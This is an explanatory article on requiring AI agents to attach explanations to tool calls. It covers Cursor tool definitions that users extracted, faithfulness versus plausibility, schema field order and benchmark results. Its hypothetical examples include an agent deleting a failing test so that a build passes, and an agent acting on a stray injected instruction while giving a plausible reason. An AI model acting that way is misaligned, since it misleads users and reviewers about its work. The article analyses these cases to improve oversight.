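# Requiring language models to explain every action: whether stated explanations keep an agent on its goal or only look plausible

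## What it means to require an explanation with every action

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop: it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again until it considers the task done. Its actions may be searches, file edits, purchases or commands on someone's computer, so the people who build agents want to keep them on task and see what they are doing. One easy and common method is to require the model to write a sentence with each action explaining why it is taking that action and how it serves the user's goal.

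Developers hope that requiring an explanation with every action will bring three benefits. Writing down a reason should constrain what the model does next, restating the goal should keep the agent on its plan, and reading the reason should help a person judge whether the action is right. A common objection is that a language model can write a convincing reason for an action that had a different cause. How much this objection applies depends a good deal on how the agent produces its text and in what order.

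### One turn of an agent

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user types "Add an architecture diagram to the README.md". The software around the model, called the harness, then assembles a prompt, which is all the text the model will read. The prompt contains general instructions, the agent's permissions, the folder it is working in, the user's request and a set of tool definitions. A tool definition is structured text that gives a tool's name, a plain-English description and a list of required and optional arguments. For example, the `shell` tool takes a command and, optionally, a working directory and a time limit.

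The model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token from all the tokens before it. The software picks one and appends it, and the model computes again. The model generates a tool call the same way, as text in a fixed format that it has learned to write when a task requires an action. In Bolin's example, the model writes a call to `shell` with the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file's contents.

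At that point nothing has happened on the computer. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model emits a request, and other code carries it out. In the format described in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the request contains an identifier, a tool name and an input. The harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This can repeat for hundreds of calls, until the model writes an ordinary message to the user instead of another call.

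Order matters here, because a token can depend on the tokens before it and never on those after it. Let $c$ be the prompt, $e$ an explanation and $a$ the rest of the tool call. If the explanation comes first, the probability of the whole is

$$p(e, a \mid c) = p(e \mid c)\; p(a \mid c, e)$$

so the model writes the arguments with its own explanation already in front of it. If the explanation comes last, the product is $p(a \mid c)\; p(e \mid c, a)$, and the arguments stand before the first word of the explanation exists. The explanation can then still affect later actions. Bolin points out that each prompt in Codex is an exact prefix of the next one, which means that a sentence from the third call is still there at the thirtieth, unless the harness has meanwhile replaced the conversation with a shorter version to save space.

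### The explanation field

The tool definitions for the agent built into Cursor, a code editor, are a good example of this practice. Outsiders know them because users got the agent to disclose them. *Cursor Agent System Prompt (March 2025)*, published by the user sshh12, lists twelve tools, nine of which have an argument named `explanation`. The model is told to fill it with one sentence on why it is using the tool and "how it contributes to the goal". The nine include the tools for reading and searching files, running terminal commands and deleting files. For the tool that retrieves recent changes to the project, the explanation is the only argument.

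A call to Cursor's `delete_file` might have this input:

```json
{
  "target_file": "settings_old.json",
  "explanation": "It is a duplicate, and removing it tidies the project."
}
```

Only the first line affects the deletion. *How Cursor (AI IDE) Works*, a commentary on the same prompt by the person who extracted it, calls the explanation a "non-functional parameter".

Cursor required an explanation for only some of its tools. In the March 2025 definitions, only `file_search` requires one, and the model may leave it out elsewhere. A later set, extracted by the user adiasg in October 2025 and published in *Cursor GPT-5 System Prompt*, has the same sentence word for word. It requires the explanation for semantic code search and makes it optional for deleting files, running commands and searching the web. The sample explanations are short ("Find auth flow"). In a thread on Cursor's forum,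 *Is there a list of Cursor tools available to external models?*, users list the tools under newer names such as Shell, Read and Delete, so the wording may have changed again.

The March prompt separately requires the model to tell the user, in ordinary prose, why it is about to call a tool. *How Cursor (AI IDE) Works* gives a mundane reason for this. The chat looks stuck for a few seconds while the model writes a call, and a sentence of prose reassures the user that something is happening. The sentence can do this without being accurate.

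Other developers have written general-purpose software that adds the field to existing tools. Tzolov (2025), in *Explainable AI Agents*, describes a version for Spring AI, a framework for building AI applications in Java. The software intercepts each tool definition before it reaches the model and adds arguments such as `innerThought`. When the model calls the tool, the software removes the extra arguments, logs or stores them, and can pass only the original ones to the tool. For example, when a user asks what to wear in Amsterdam, the model fills in the location and adds a sentence about needing the weather to suggest clothing, but the weather tool receives only "Amsterdam". ToolRegistry, a library for managing such tools, does the same with a field called `toolcall_reason`. With this approach, developers don't have to rewrite the tools, including those that belong to someone else.

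The idea of pairing actions with written reasons goes back at least to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). An agent ordinarily picks an action $a_t$ from a set $\mathcal{A}$ based on its context $c_t$, the record of what it has seen and done so far. *ReAct* enlarged the set to $\mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the space of all language, so that the agent could also choose to write a sentence, called a thought. A thought $\hat{a}_t$ changes nothing in the outside world and returns no result, but it is added to the context, $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$, and so may change later actions. The team showed a large language model a few worked examples that people had written in this style, and reported better results than from examples with the thoughts removed.

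The ReAct paper already claims all three benefits: thoughts support later actions, help the model "induce, track, and update action plans", and let people understand the "decision basis" of an action. But a ReAct thought is a separate step, and in tasks with many actions the model decided when to write one. An explanation field in every tool definition prompts the model to write a sentence at every step, whether or not it is useful, and often in the middle of the call it is supposed to explain.

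### Four properties of an explanation

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a project folder, and the agent deletes `settings_old.json` and writes "it is a duplicate". That explanation could be good in at least four ways.

An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces its reader. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, call an explanation plausible when it is "coherent with human reasoning and understanding". Plausibility therefore depends on the reader, and someone who knows the project may reject an explanation that a stranger accepts.

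An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes the process that produced the action. Agarwal and colleagues require that it "accurately represents the reasoning of the underlying model". For the deleted file, this means that the model deleted it because it matched another file, that the model would have kept it if it had judged the contents to be different, and that the explanation omits no other important factor.

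An explanation is *consistent* if it agrees with what the agent does. An agent that writes "it is a duplicate, so I am removing this copy and keeping the other" should delete that copy and keep the other.

An explanation is *causally effective* if a different explanation would have led to a different action. In the notation above, this means that $p(a \mid c, e)$ differs from $p(a \mid c, e')$, where $e'$ is the different explanation. For example, one could replace "it is a duplicate" with "it is the only backup" and check whether the model still deletes the file.

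These properties often occur together, which is why people run them together. Each can also occur with the other three absent:

| The only property that holds | What happened |
|---|---|
| Plausible | The agent picks the file because it comes first in the folder, and then adds "it is a duplicate, so I am removing the older copy". It has deleted the newer copy. A reader who does not look at the dates is satisfied. |
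| Faithful | The agent mistakes the file for a duplicate, deletes it for that reason, and then adds "it is a duplicate, so I am moving it to the archive". The reader can see that the two files differ greatly in size and does not believe it. |
| Consistent | A stray instruction in a document makes the agent delete the file. It then adds "it is a duplicate, so I am removing this copy and keeping the other", and that is what it has done. The reader knows that two programs each need their own copy and finds the reason absurd. |
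| Causally effective | The user remarks that the folder looks crowded. This leads the agent to write, before anything else, "`settings_old.json` is a duplicate of `settings.json`". Without that sentence it would have deleted nothing. It then copies the wrong name out of its own sentence and deletes `settings.json`. The reader can see that the files differ. |

In the last case, the explanation brings about the action but is not a true account of it. The user's remark led the model to write the explanation, which does not mention the remark. Whether the files matched had no effect on the action.

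Faithful explanations of wrong actions are valuable, as the second case suggests. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model can reach an incorrect result and still explain correctly how it got there. A reader who learns that the agent really believed the two files were duplicates knows what to repair. An explanation that is plausible and consistent but unfaithful is more worrying, because it gives the reader no sign of a problem.

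There are reasons to expect models' explanations to sound plausible without being accurate. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the plausibility to training on human writing and then on human feedback, which teaches a model what a sensible reason sounds like. No comparable training teaches it to report its own workings correctly, because nobody has a record of its true reasoning to check the report against. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about that process. These arguments do not by themselves show that any given explanation is false, but experiments have found models leaving out things that changed their answers.

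### Reasoning, explanation and later account

Some of the confusion about explanations comes from treating three different texts as one.

*Reasoning* is free-form text that the model writes before it answers or acts. Many current models produce it at length, and the user often cannot see it. In Bolin's example, it reaches the harness as an encrypted item with a short readable summary, and the tool call follows as a separate item. An *explanation*, as used here, is sent with the action, inside the tool call. A *later account* is what the model writes when somebody asks, perhaps twenty actions later, why it deleted a file. The model reads the transcript, including any explanation it gave at the time, and writes a reply consistent with it. This reply can affect only what happens next, because the file has already been deleted.

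Descriptions of the explanation field blur these distinctions. Tzolov calls the added arguments the model's "inner thoughts" and promises "visibility into why an LLM makes decisions". The developer gets a string that the model wrote because a tool definition included a field for it, and that string may or may not accurately summarize the model's reasoning.

The difference has grown as models have changed. In March 2025 Cursor's prompt identified the model as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no separate reasoning stage, so the `explanation` argument could be one of the few places where the model put anything into words before committing to an action. The GPT-5 prompt of October 2025 lists an "analysis" channel separate from those for commentary and the final answer. A model with such a channel can weigh its options there and then write "Find auth flow" in the `explanation` field. The choice may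 already be settled by then, in which case the field only labels it and does less to steer the newer model than the older one, though it may be as useful to a reader as before.

### What each claimed benefit requires

*How Cursor (AI IDE) Works* states the first benefit in its strong form, saying that the explanation parameter "forces the LLM to reason about what arguments it will pass in" and so improves tool calling. For that to be true, the explanation has to come before the arguments it is meant to improve. In the October 2025 definition of `delete_file`, the path comes before the explanation, so a model that fills them in that order has chosen the file before it gives a reason. A different explanation must also, at least sometimes, cause the model to choose different arguments. Finally, these changes must improve the arguments on average, since a mistaken explanation constrains what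 follows as firmly as a correct one. Yao and colleagues saw something similar in ReAct, where a frequent failure was that the model repeated its earlier thoughts and actions and could not get out of the loop.

The second benefit, keeping an agent aligned with its plan, applies to a whole series of actions. During a long task, the context fills with file contents and error messages, and the original request ends up far from the text the model is writing. Explaining at every step how the action serves the goal restates the goal near the end of the context, where the model continues. This can work only if the explanation states the goal correctly and the agent then keeps to the goal more often than it otherwise would. The model must also sometimes try to link an action to the goal, find no link, and take a different action instead.

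That last condition is the doubtful one. Cursor's wording calls for an explanation of how the tool contributes to the goal, which assumes that it does. An agent that must get a failing build to pass can delete the failing test and write "removing this test lets the build pass". This explanation matches the action, may well be faithful, and mentions the goal, but the user wanted working software and didn't get it. To find out whether explanations help here, one has to compare the actions with what the user asked for rather than with the explanations.

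The third benefit is to the person overseeing the agent. Preloop, a system that controls which tool calls an agent may make, can require a justification and show it in the approval request, so that reviewers can make better-informed decisions. *Embedded Explaining*, a design pattern for agents from Mankind Technologies, requires the model to give its goal, its reason for choosing the tool, the context and the outcome it expects, partly on the grounds that users cannot trust decisions they do not understand. Reviewers benefit only if they judge actions more accurately with the explanation than without it, which requires explanations of bad actions to be less convincing than explanations of good ones. If both are equally convincing, reviewers become more confident without becoming more accurate.

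A reviewer needs an agent's explanation to be true about both the action's circumstances and the model's reason for acting. If an agent deletes a file and explains, "It is a duplicate," the reviewer can check the claim about the file by comparing the two files. If that claim is true and the user wanted duplicates deleted, the deletion is fine whatever the model's actual reason was. But the explanation also implies that the model deleted the file because it was a duplicate, which inspecting the folder can't confirm. This second claim matters whenever the reviewer relies on the reason beyond the single case, for example to let the agent handle the next fifty files unsupervised or to conclude that no stray instruction caused the deletion.

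ConnectOnion's *An Action Is Not a Reason* (2026) describes why the developers of an agent framework removed the claim to faithfulness from their logs. Their interface had a field named `reason` above each call. When the agent ran `uname -a`, a command that prints the name and version of the operating system, it wrote that it needed to inspect the system because the user had asked it to verify release readiness. The developers concluded, "ask for a reason, and it will try to justify itself". They renamed the field `summary`, and the log now reads "Check the operating system". A reader can check whether that line is consistent with the command, but it no longer includes any claim to faithfulness, which the developers consider an improvement.

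The first two benefits, then, require the explanation to have an effect, but not to be true of the model. Suppose an agent writes "I should compare the contents before deleting anything" only because such sentences are common in its training data, and then compares the contents. The sentence has had its effect, even though it does not report a doubt that the model had. The third benefit requires the explanation to be true, whether or not it has an effect. A sentence that the model adds after the path cannot have influenced the choice of path, but it may still correctly report what did. An experiment in which explanations improve an agent's actions therefore does not establish whether a reviewer should believe them, and an experiment that finds them unfaithful does not show that they are useless to the agent.

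The two requirements can even conflict. Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that a faithful explanation presupposes a decision separate from the explaining, but asking a model to explain itself may change what it decides. A developer who wants better actions will welcome that change, but it is a problem for a reviewer who wants to know how the agent behaves when nobody asks for reasons. The request for an explanation has helped produce the action, and the explanation is unlikely to mention it.

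## Where to put the explanation and what to ask for

A developer who adds an explanation to a tool has to decide where in the call it goes, whether the model may skip it, which tools need it and what the field asks for. Here is the file-deleting tool from the earlier example before any of those decisions:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_file",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
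      "target_file": {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["target_file"]
  }
}
```

### Before or after the arguments

The easiest change is to add the explanation at the end:

```json
"properties": {
  "target_file": {"type": "string"},
  "explanation": {"type": "string", "description": "Why you chose this tool."}
},
"required": ["target_file"]
```

ToolRegistry's *Rationale-Augmented Tool Calling* describes putting the explanation after the tool's arguments. In its example, the library appends `toolcall_reason` to a weather tool whose only argument is `city`, so the model writes "Tokyo" and then why it is asking about Tokyo. Spring AI also appends its extra fields after the weather tool's own `location`. Tzolov correctly says that developers can capture the model's reasoning before each tool runs, but the model has already written the location by then. An explanation written after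 the arguments can't improve them, though it can improve the arguments of later calls.

In the Cursor tool definitions of March 2025 that sshh12 published, every tool's arguments are in alphabetical order, so the position of `explanation` depends on spelling. It comes first in the tools for deleting files, listing folders and searching code, but after `command` in the terminal tool. The sorting may be an artefact of the extraction. Where Cursor's developers cared about order, they asked for it in words. For the editing tool, they told the model to give `target_file` before the other arguments, although it comes last alphabetically, and a sample call that a user posted under the definitions does put it first.

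Whether a model follows the listed order also depends on the API. According to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, which describes a feature that forces output to fit a schema, the model produces keys in the schema's order. Google's Gemini API used to sort them alphabetically by default. In *Output order in structured outputs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer wanted the model to fill in `reasoning` before `primary_categories` so that the reasoning could improve the categories. The categories came first until the developer renamed `reasoning` to `explanation`, which comes before `primary_categories` alphabetically. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* has since announced that the API keeps the schema's order for Gemini 2.5 and later models.

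Anthropic's rule is easier to trip over. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, Claude writes the required properties first, in their listed order, and the optional ones after them. Cursor's old `delete_file` lists the explanation first but requires only the path. A developer who enforced that schema on Claude today would therefore get the path first and the explanation second. To get the explanation first, the developer has to list it first and also require it:

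```json
"properties": {
  "explanation": {"type": "string", "description": "Why you chose this tool."},
  "target_file": {"type": "string"}
},
"required": ["explanation", "target_file"]
```

Putting the explanation first also has a drawback. The model describes the deletion before writing the path, and may then write a path that doesn't match its description. An explanation written after the arguments can refer to them directly, so it is more likely to match them. A developer who wants a label for a log may reasonably prefer to put the explanation at the end.

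### The tool's name and earlier reasoning

Even an explanation in first place usually comes after the name of the tool, because the name precedes the arguments in the formats described here. With $n$ for the name and $a$ now only for the remaining arguments, the earlier formula for an explanation that comes first becomes

$$p(n, e, a \mid c) = p(n \mid c)\; p(e \mid c, n)\; p(a \mid c, n, e)$$

and the first factor does not contain $e$. By the time the model explains why it is deleting the file, it has already chosen to delete rather than to move or rename. In Cursor's tool for listing recent changes, which takes no other argument, there is nothing left in the call for the explanation to influence.

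An explanation can affect the choice of tool only if the model writes it before the call. Baeldung, a Java tutorial site, shows how to ask for this in the system prompt, the general instructions that the model reads first. For each tool it plans to call, the model must write a separate tagged block with the reason for using the tool, the information it expects, the advantage over alternatives and a confidence value. In a test about parking in Manhattan, the model wrote one block about street parking and one about metered parking, and called both tools. But the first line of the template is the tool's name, so the model still names a tool before it argues for it, and the explanation again follows the choice. A template that asked for the alternatives first and the name last would make the comparison more likely to affect the choice.

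The explanation field has less influence when the model has already reasoned before the call. Including the reasoning $r$, which Anthropic describes as text that Claude draws on to produce its response, changes the last factor above to $p(a \mid c, r, n, e)$. If $r$ already contains "delete `settings_old.json`, it matches `settings.json`", the model can copy the path from there, and changing $e$ will probably have little effect on $a$. The field can still settle details that the reasoning left open, and it matters more for a model that runs with reasoning switched off to save time.

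### Required or optional, and for which tools

ToolRegistry leaves its field optional, so a model that omits it causes no error. In Spring AI, the developer defines the extra fields in a small data type, which describes each field and marks it as required or optional. Tzolov's example requires the inner thought and a list of notes to remember, and makes a confidence level optional. When the model calls a tool, Spring AI passes the extra fields to a function the developer supplies and can strip them before the tool runs.

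Baeldung objects that the schema the model sees then no longer matches the tool's real contract, and that merging and stripping the extra fields takes more code. A request in the system prompt avoids both problems and works with any provider, but the model can ignore it, and software has to find the explanation in loosely structured text. Baeldung suggests prompting for general guidance and adding fields only where a developer needs a firmer guarantee. An added field can also have the same name as a real one. ToolRegistry reserves the name `toolcall_reason` and strips it from every call, so a tool with a real argument of that name would never receive it.

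OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules give developers a reason to make the explanation field required. OpenAI's strict schemas require every parameter, and a developer can imitate an optional one only by allowing the value `null`. Anthropic allows optional parameters but limits a request to 20 strictly enforced tools and 24 optional parameters across them. An optional explanation on each of 20 tools would use 20 of the 24.

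A required field guarantees only that the model returns a string. OpenAI warns that a model always tries to fit the schema, and may make things up when the input does not suit it. An agent with no good reason for a deletion will presumably still write a plausible one. OpenAI suggests giving the model a fixed sentence to return when the input is unsuitable, and the same approach works here. The field's description can allow the answer "no clear link to the request", and the harness can then hold back any call that contains those words. It would take testing to find out whether models would use this answer often enough.

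It makes sense to require an explanation where the action is hard to undo or the arguments do not reveal its purpose, but not for tools that list a folder. ToolRegistry makes this easy with a switch for each tool. Cursor's choice in March 2025 to require an explanation only for file search is hard to defend, because a search cannot damage anything, while a deletion or a terminal command can. Cursor's editing tool has no `explanation`, but it requires a sentence called `instructions`, which describes the edit for a weaker model that applies it, so a wrong description could spoil the edit.

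### What to ask for

Suppose that the agent wants to compare the two settings files before deleting one, and runs `diff settings.json settings_old.json`. The field could ask for four different things:

| Request | What the model might write | What a reader can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| A reason | "The user wants a tidy folder, so I need to know whether this file is redundant." | The user's request |
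| A description | "Compare the two settings files" | The command |
| An expected result | "No output, because the files are identical" | The output |
| A typed purpose | `test` | The kind of command |

When ConnectOnion renamed `reason` to `summary`, it stopped asking the agent why it was acting and asked it to describe the operation instead. Its developers doubted that the stated reasons were faithful. They also found that the reasons ran longer than the useful result and turned one quiet event into a block of prose on a phone. They argue that "why" belongs in the conversation, where a person can question it. This evidence is practitioners' experience with one framework and one replayed example. The change also has a drawback, since a description of the operation does not mention the goal and so cannot remind the agent of it.

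An expected result is useful to ask for because it can soon be checked against what happens. One of Tzolov's examples includes an optional `expectedOutcome` and code that records it for this comparison, and ToolRegistry's description calls for the reason and the expectation in one sentence. The request needs careful wording, because almost any output would satisfy a vague expectation such as "information about the file". Position matters less for an expectation, which is useful as long as the model writes it before the tool runs. If it comes at the end of the call, it can also refer to the exact command.

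With a typed purpose, the model picks a label from a short list such as `inspect`, `change`, `test` and `undo`, usually alongside a mandatory sentence of free text. Developers who favour this argue that the command alone doesn't always show its purpose, since an agent may run a test suite either to check a suspicion or to confirm finished work. They also argue that choosing a label makes the agent decide what it is doing. Software can count the types, require approval for every `change`, and reject an `inspect` call whose command deletes something, but a label that fits the command may still misstate the purpose. For `delete_file` the type adds nothing, since the tool does only one kind of thing. Like ConnectOnion's case for summaries, the case for types is based on practitioners' experience rather than controlled comparisons.

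Anthropic warns that a property asking for the model's thinking or step-by-step reasoning might lead Claude to refuse, with the label `reasoning_extraction`, and advises asking for a short explanation instead. After such a refusal, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* advises changing the prompt rather than retrying on another model. Tzolov's description of `innerThought` begins "Your step-by-step reasoning for why you're calling this tool", which is close to the wording Anthropic advises against.

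With these choices made, the definition might look like this:

```json
"properties": {
  "explanation": {
    "type": "string",
    "description": "One short sentence: which part of the user's request calls for this deletion. If none does, write 'no clear link to the request'."
  },
  "target_file": {"type": "string"},
  "expected_result": {
    "type": "string",
    "description": "What should still work after the deletion, and how to check it."
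  }
},
"required": ["explanation", "target_file", "expected_result"]
```

### Whether a fixed format harms reasoning

If the explanation is supposed to improve the tool call's arguments, the model has to do some of its reasoning inside a JSON string. Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether that makes the reasoning worse.

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on reasoning and classification tasks, with answers in ordinary prose or in increasingly strict formats. The models generally reasoned worse under stricter formats. On school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 scored 75% when it had to answer in JSON of any shape and 49% when the prompt also fixed the fields. On classification tasks, strict JSON did as well as prose or better in several cases. In a task that asks for the last letters of several names, every GPT-3.5 reply in JSON mode put the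 answer before the reason. The model had answered without reasoning and then justified the answer, so its poor score on that task reflects the order of the fields more than the use of JSON.

That November, Kurt published a rebuttal, *Say What You Mean*, for .txt, a company that builds software for structured output. He found that one of the JSON prompts told the model to use "the tool" without mentioning JSON or naming any fields. With repaired prompts, Llama-3-8B did slightly better with enforced structure than without it on all three reasoning tasks, including 77% against 73% on the last-letter task. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (Castillo, 2024) confirmed this for Llama but not for GPT-4o-mini. When GPT-4o-mini had to track objects through a series of swaps, it scored 95% in prose and 90% under an enforced schema. With three worked examples in the prompt, it scored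 93% in prose and 66% under the schema.

These tests mixed the effect of asking for a format in the prompt with the effect of enforcing it by blocking every token that would break it. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) later varied the two independently. In six models with downloadable weights, the request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcement lowered it by a further 1.6. Three of the newer commercial models gained slightly on average when asked for a format. Letting the models that lost accuracy reason freely before formatting their answers recovered most of the loss.

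Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, go further and argue that enforcement by itself cannot hurt. If the correct answer $Y^*$ fits the format, and the prompt $x$ and the preceding reasoning $R$ stay the same, then blocking invalid tokens and rescaling the rest gives

$$P_C(Y^* \mid x, R) = \frac{P(Y^* \mid x, R)}{Z^*}, \qquad 0 < Z^* \le 1$$

where $Z^*$ multiplies together, for each step on the way to the correct answer, the share of probability that the model gave to permitted tokens. Dividing by a number no greater than one cannot lower the chance of a correct answer. The proof holds $R$ fixed, though. It therefore covers the answer and leaves open whether a model reasons as well inside a `reason` field as outside it. In their experiments on eleven open models, reasoning inside JSON often trailed free reasoning. On the last-letter task, Qwen3.5-9B scored 77%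 with a `reason` field and 92% when it reasoned in prose and a second step put the answer into JSON. The smaller Qwen3-8B went the other way, with 78% against 74%.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) instead attributes most of the harm to enforcing the format, which caused a measured loss of 1.2 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) suggests that small models might be affected more because keeping to the format takes up a larger share of their capacity. The dangerous outcome is a wrong answer in a valid schema, because no parser will catch it.

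These results differ too much between models to support a general rule that JSON harms reasoning, and none of them comes from the strongest models of late 2026. Lee and colleagues also warn against extending their findings to function calling, where a correct output must have the right structure. An agent has to write the arguments of a call in a fixed format anyway, but the developer can choose whether the model must also reason in that format. Letting it reason before the call is safer, and the explanation field can then stay short. If the model cannot reason first, the developer should test that model on the same tasks with and without the field.

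### What it costs

If a model makes 100 calls in a task and writes a 30-token explanation for each, it writes 3,000 extra tokens. At an assumed 60 tokens a second, that adds half a second to each call and 50 seconds to the task.

The harness also sends each explanation back to the model with every later prompt. The first one appears in 100 further prompts and the last in one, the prompt for the final message. The total is

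$$30 \times (100 + 99 + \dots + 1) = 30 \times 5{,}050 = 151{,}500$$

tokens of extra input. What this costs depends on caching, which lets a provider charge less for text that it has already processed. Suppose that an output token costs five times as much as an input token, and that a cached input token costs a tenth of a fresh one. Writing the explanations then costs as much as 15,000 fresh input tokens, and rereading them costs about the same again. Without caching, the rereading costs ten times as much as the writing. The field's own description adds a little. At 35 tokens in each of nine tools, as in Cursor, it comes to about 32,000 input tokens over the 101 prompts, most of them cached.

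Longer explanations take proportionally more tokens and time. The blocks in Baeldung's test were nearly 500 characters each, or roughly 120 tokens. At that length, explaining 100 calls would take 12,000 output tokens and more than three minutes. It would also add about 600,000 input tokens, because later prompts repeat the earlier explanations. Tzolov advises developers to keep the added fields few, because they use tokens and can confuse the model. A one-sentence explanation uses few tokens compared with reasoning, which Anthropic bills as output even when it does not return the text. A model that reasons for 300 tokens before each call already writes ten times as many tokens as a one-sentence explanation adds.

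## Testing whether explanations improve the choice of tool and arguments

The most direct test of the claim that an explanation improves a tool call comes from Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Augmented Function Calling*. They added a `think` parameter to each tool's definition and ran seven models with and without it on ToolBench, a benchmark built from more than 16,000 real web services. As in Spring AI and ToolRegistry, the software removes the extra parameter before it calls the service. The paper uses the earlier formula for an explanation that comes first, in its own notation:

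$$P(\mathcal{P}, \text{think} \mid x, \mathcal{C}) = P(\text{think} \mid x, \mathcal{C})\; P(\mathcal{P} \mid x, \mathcal{C}, \text{think})$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ stands for the tool's arguments, $x$ is the user's input and $\mathcal{C}$ is the rest of the context. As a statement about probabilities this is always true, whether or not the text helps, but it matches the order of writing only if `think` comes first. The paper registers `think` as an optional parameter and does not specify its position. Under Anthropic's current ordering rule for enforced schemas, an optional parameter would come last.

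Complicated arguments also get explanations of their own. In a database query, for example, the model might justify its choice of table and its filter separately. A score decides which arguments $p_i$ qualify:

$$\psi(p_i) = \sigma\big(\alpha_1\,\text{dep}(p_i) + \alpha_2\,\text{type}(p_i) + \alpha_3\,\text{constraint}(p_i)\big)$$

The three terms, each between 0 and 1, measure how much the argument depends on others, how complex its data type is and how strict its validation rules are. An argument that scores above 0.6 gets its own explanation. If $\sigma$ is the usual logistic function, this threshold corresponds to a weighted sum of about 0.41. The paper gives no values for the weights, so a developer can't tell which arguments would qualify.

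The pass rate is the percentage of tasks that the agent completes within ten tool calls:

| Model | Without `think` | With `think` | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.3 | 29.7 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.7 | 31.2 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 40.5 | 42.7 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 44.2 | 46.4 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.9 | 49.0 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 59.2 | 1.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.4 | 60.3 | 1.9 |

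These averages cover three types of task, and the pass rate rose for every model on every type. The 21 increases are not independent, because the models all faced the same tasks, but their consistency is still some evidence that the improvement is real.

It is much less clear that the explanations caused the gain. GPT-4o wrote the first descriptions of the `think` parameter, and the team then refined them over five rounds using feedback from validation tasks. The full method also rewrites the tools' descriptions. Better instructions can improve a model's tool arguments even if the model writes nothing extra, and no version of the agent had the instructions without the parameter. Both agents also ran inside ReAct, so they already wrote thoughts between their actions, and the experiment measured the effect of adding a second piece of text to those thoughts.

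The paper's larger numbers come from using a language model as judge. GPT-4o compared the arguments from both agents in 1,000 cases per model. On average, it preferred those written with `think` in 69.6% of cases and those written without it in 18.2%. Yet the agents with `think` completed only about two percentage points more tasks, so most of the differences that GPT-4o rated better did not decide whether the task succeeded. In a separate comparison of whole solutions, the judge also considered the quality of the reasoning, which favours an agent that writes more of it.

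When the judge preferred the ordinary agent, the function was usually simple and had one parameter. Wei and colleagues blame "over-reasoning" in these cases. The `delete_file` tool from the earlier examples is one such function. All seven models date from 2024.

### Room to write and advice on what to write

In March 2025 Anthropic published results for a related method, the "think" tool. Claude calls the tool with some text, and the call does nothing except add that text to the context before Claude chooses its next action. Unlike the text in an explanation field, this text comes before the name of the next tool, so it can affect which tool Claude picks. Claude also decides when to write it.

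Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer while following a company's written policy. A program compares the final database with the correct one and checks that the agent gave the customer the necessary information, so the score does not depend on a judge's opinion. On the airline tasks, the think tool and a prompt with examples of how to reason about customers' requests raised Claude's success rate from 0.370 to 0.570. The tool without the examples improved on the baseline but fell well short of 0.570. On the easier retail tasks, the tool alone raised the rate from 0.783 to 0.812.

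The 20-point gain on airline tasks combines the effects of the tool, which gives the model room to write, and the examples, which advise it on what to write. Anthropic tested the tool with and without the examples but did not test the examples alone, so the results don't show how much of the gain depended on the tool. The retail result isolates the tool better, but the gain is small. *τ-bench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, lists 115 retail tasks, so 2.9 points is about three tasks. The same paper also reports that a "think" function did not improve the performance of 2024 models.

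Anthropic also measured an average gain of 1.6% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, by comparing 30 samples with the think tool to 144 without it. It found no improvement on tasks that need only one tool call or several calls at once, or on tasks with few rules to follow. It now recommends Claude's built-in extended thinking over the think tool in most cases.

In *Thinking Is Not Telling*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) make the comparison that Anthropic left out. They forced agents to call a think tool before every step, which is closer to a mandatory explanation. Across five models and three customer-service settings, success rates fell in ten of the fifteen comparisons and rose in five. GPT-5 fell from 74.8% to 69.6% on retail tasks and from 50.7% to 42.0% on airline tasks, but rose from 24.9% to 28.7% on phone tasks. GPT-4.1 fell by nearly eight points on retail tasks and rose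 by eight on airline tasks.

The team traced some of the losses to information the agent stopped giving the customer. In one case, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose that was part of a larger order. Without forced thinking, the agent explained that it could cancel only the whole order, and the customer decided to keep the order. With forced thinking, the agent wrote a private note about the request and did not mention this restriction when it asked the customer to confirm.

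Li and colleagues then added advice to the prompt, telling the agent to disclose such facts before asking for a decision. They tested the advice with and without forced thinking. These are the success rates on the retail and airline tasks together:

| Model and prompt | No forced thinking | Forced thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, original prompt | 57.8% | 52.3% |
| GPT-4o, with advice | 60.6% | 57.6% |
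| DeepSeek-V3.1, original prompt | 64.7% | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with advice | 64.9% | 62.6% |

The advice helped and the forced thinking hurt in every comparison. GPT-4o scored 57.6% with both changes and 57.8% with neither, so a test of only those two conditions would have suggested that neither change had an effect, when in fact the two effects nearly cancel out.

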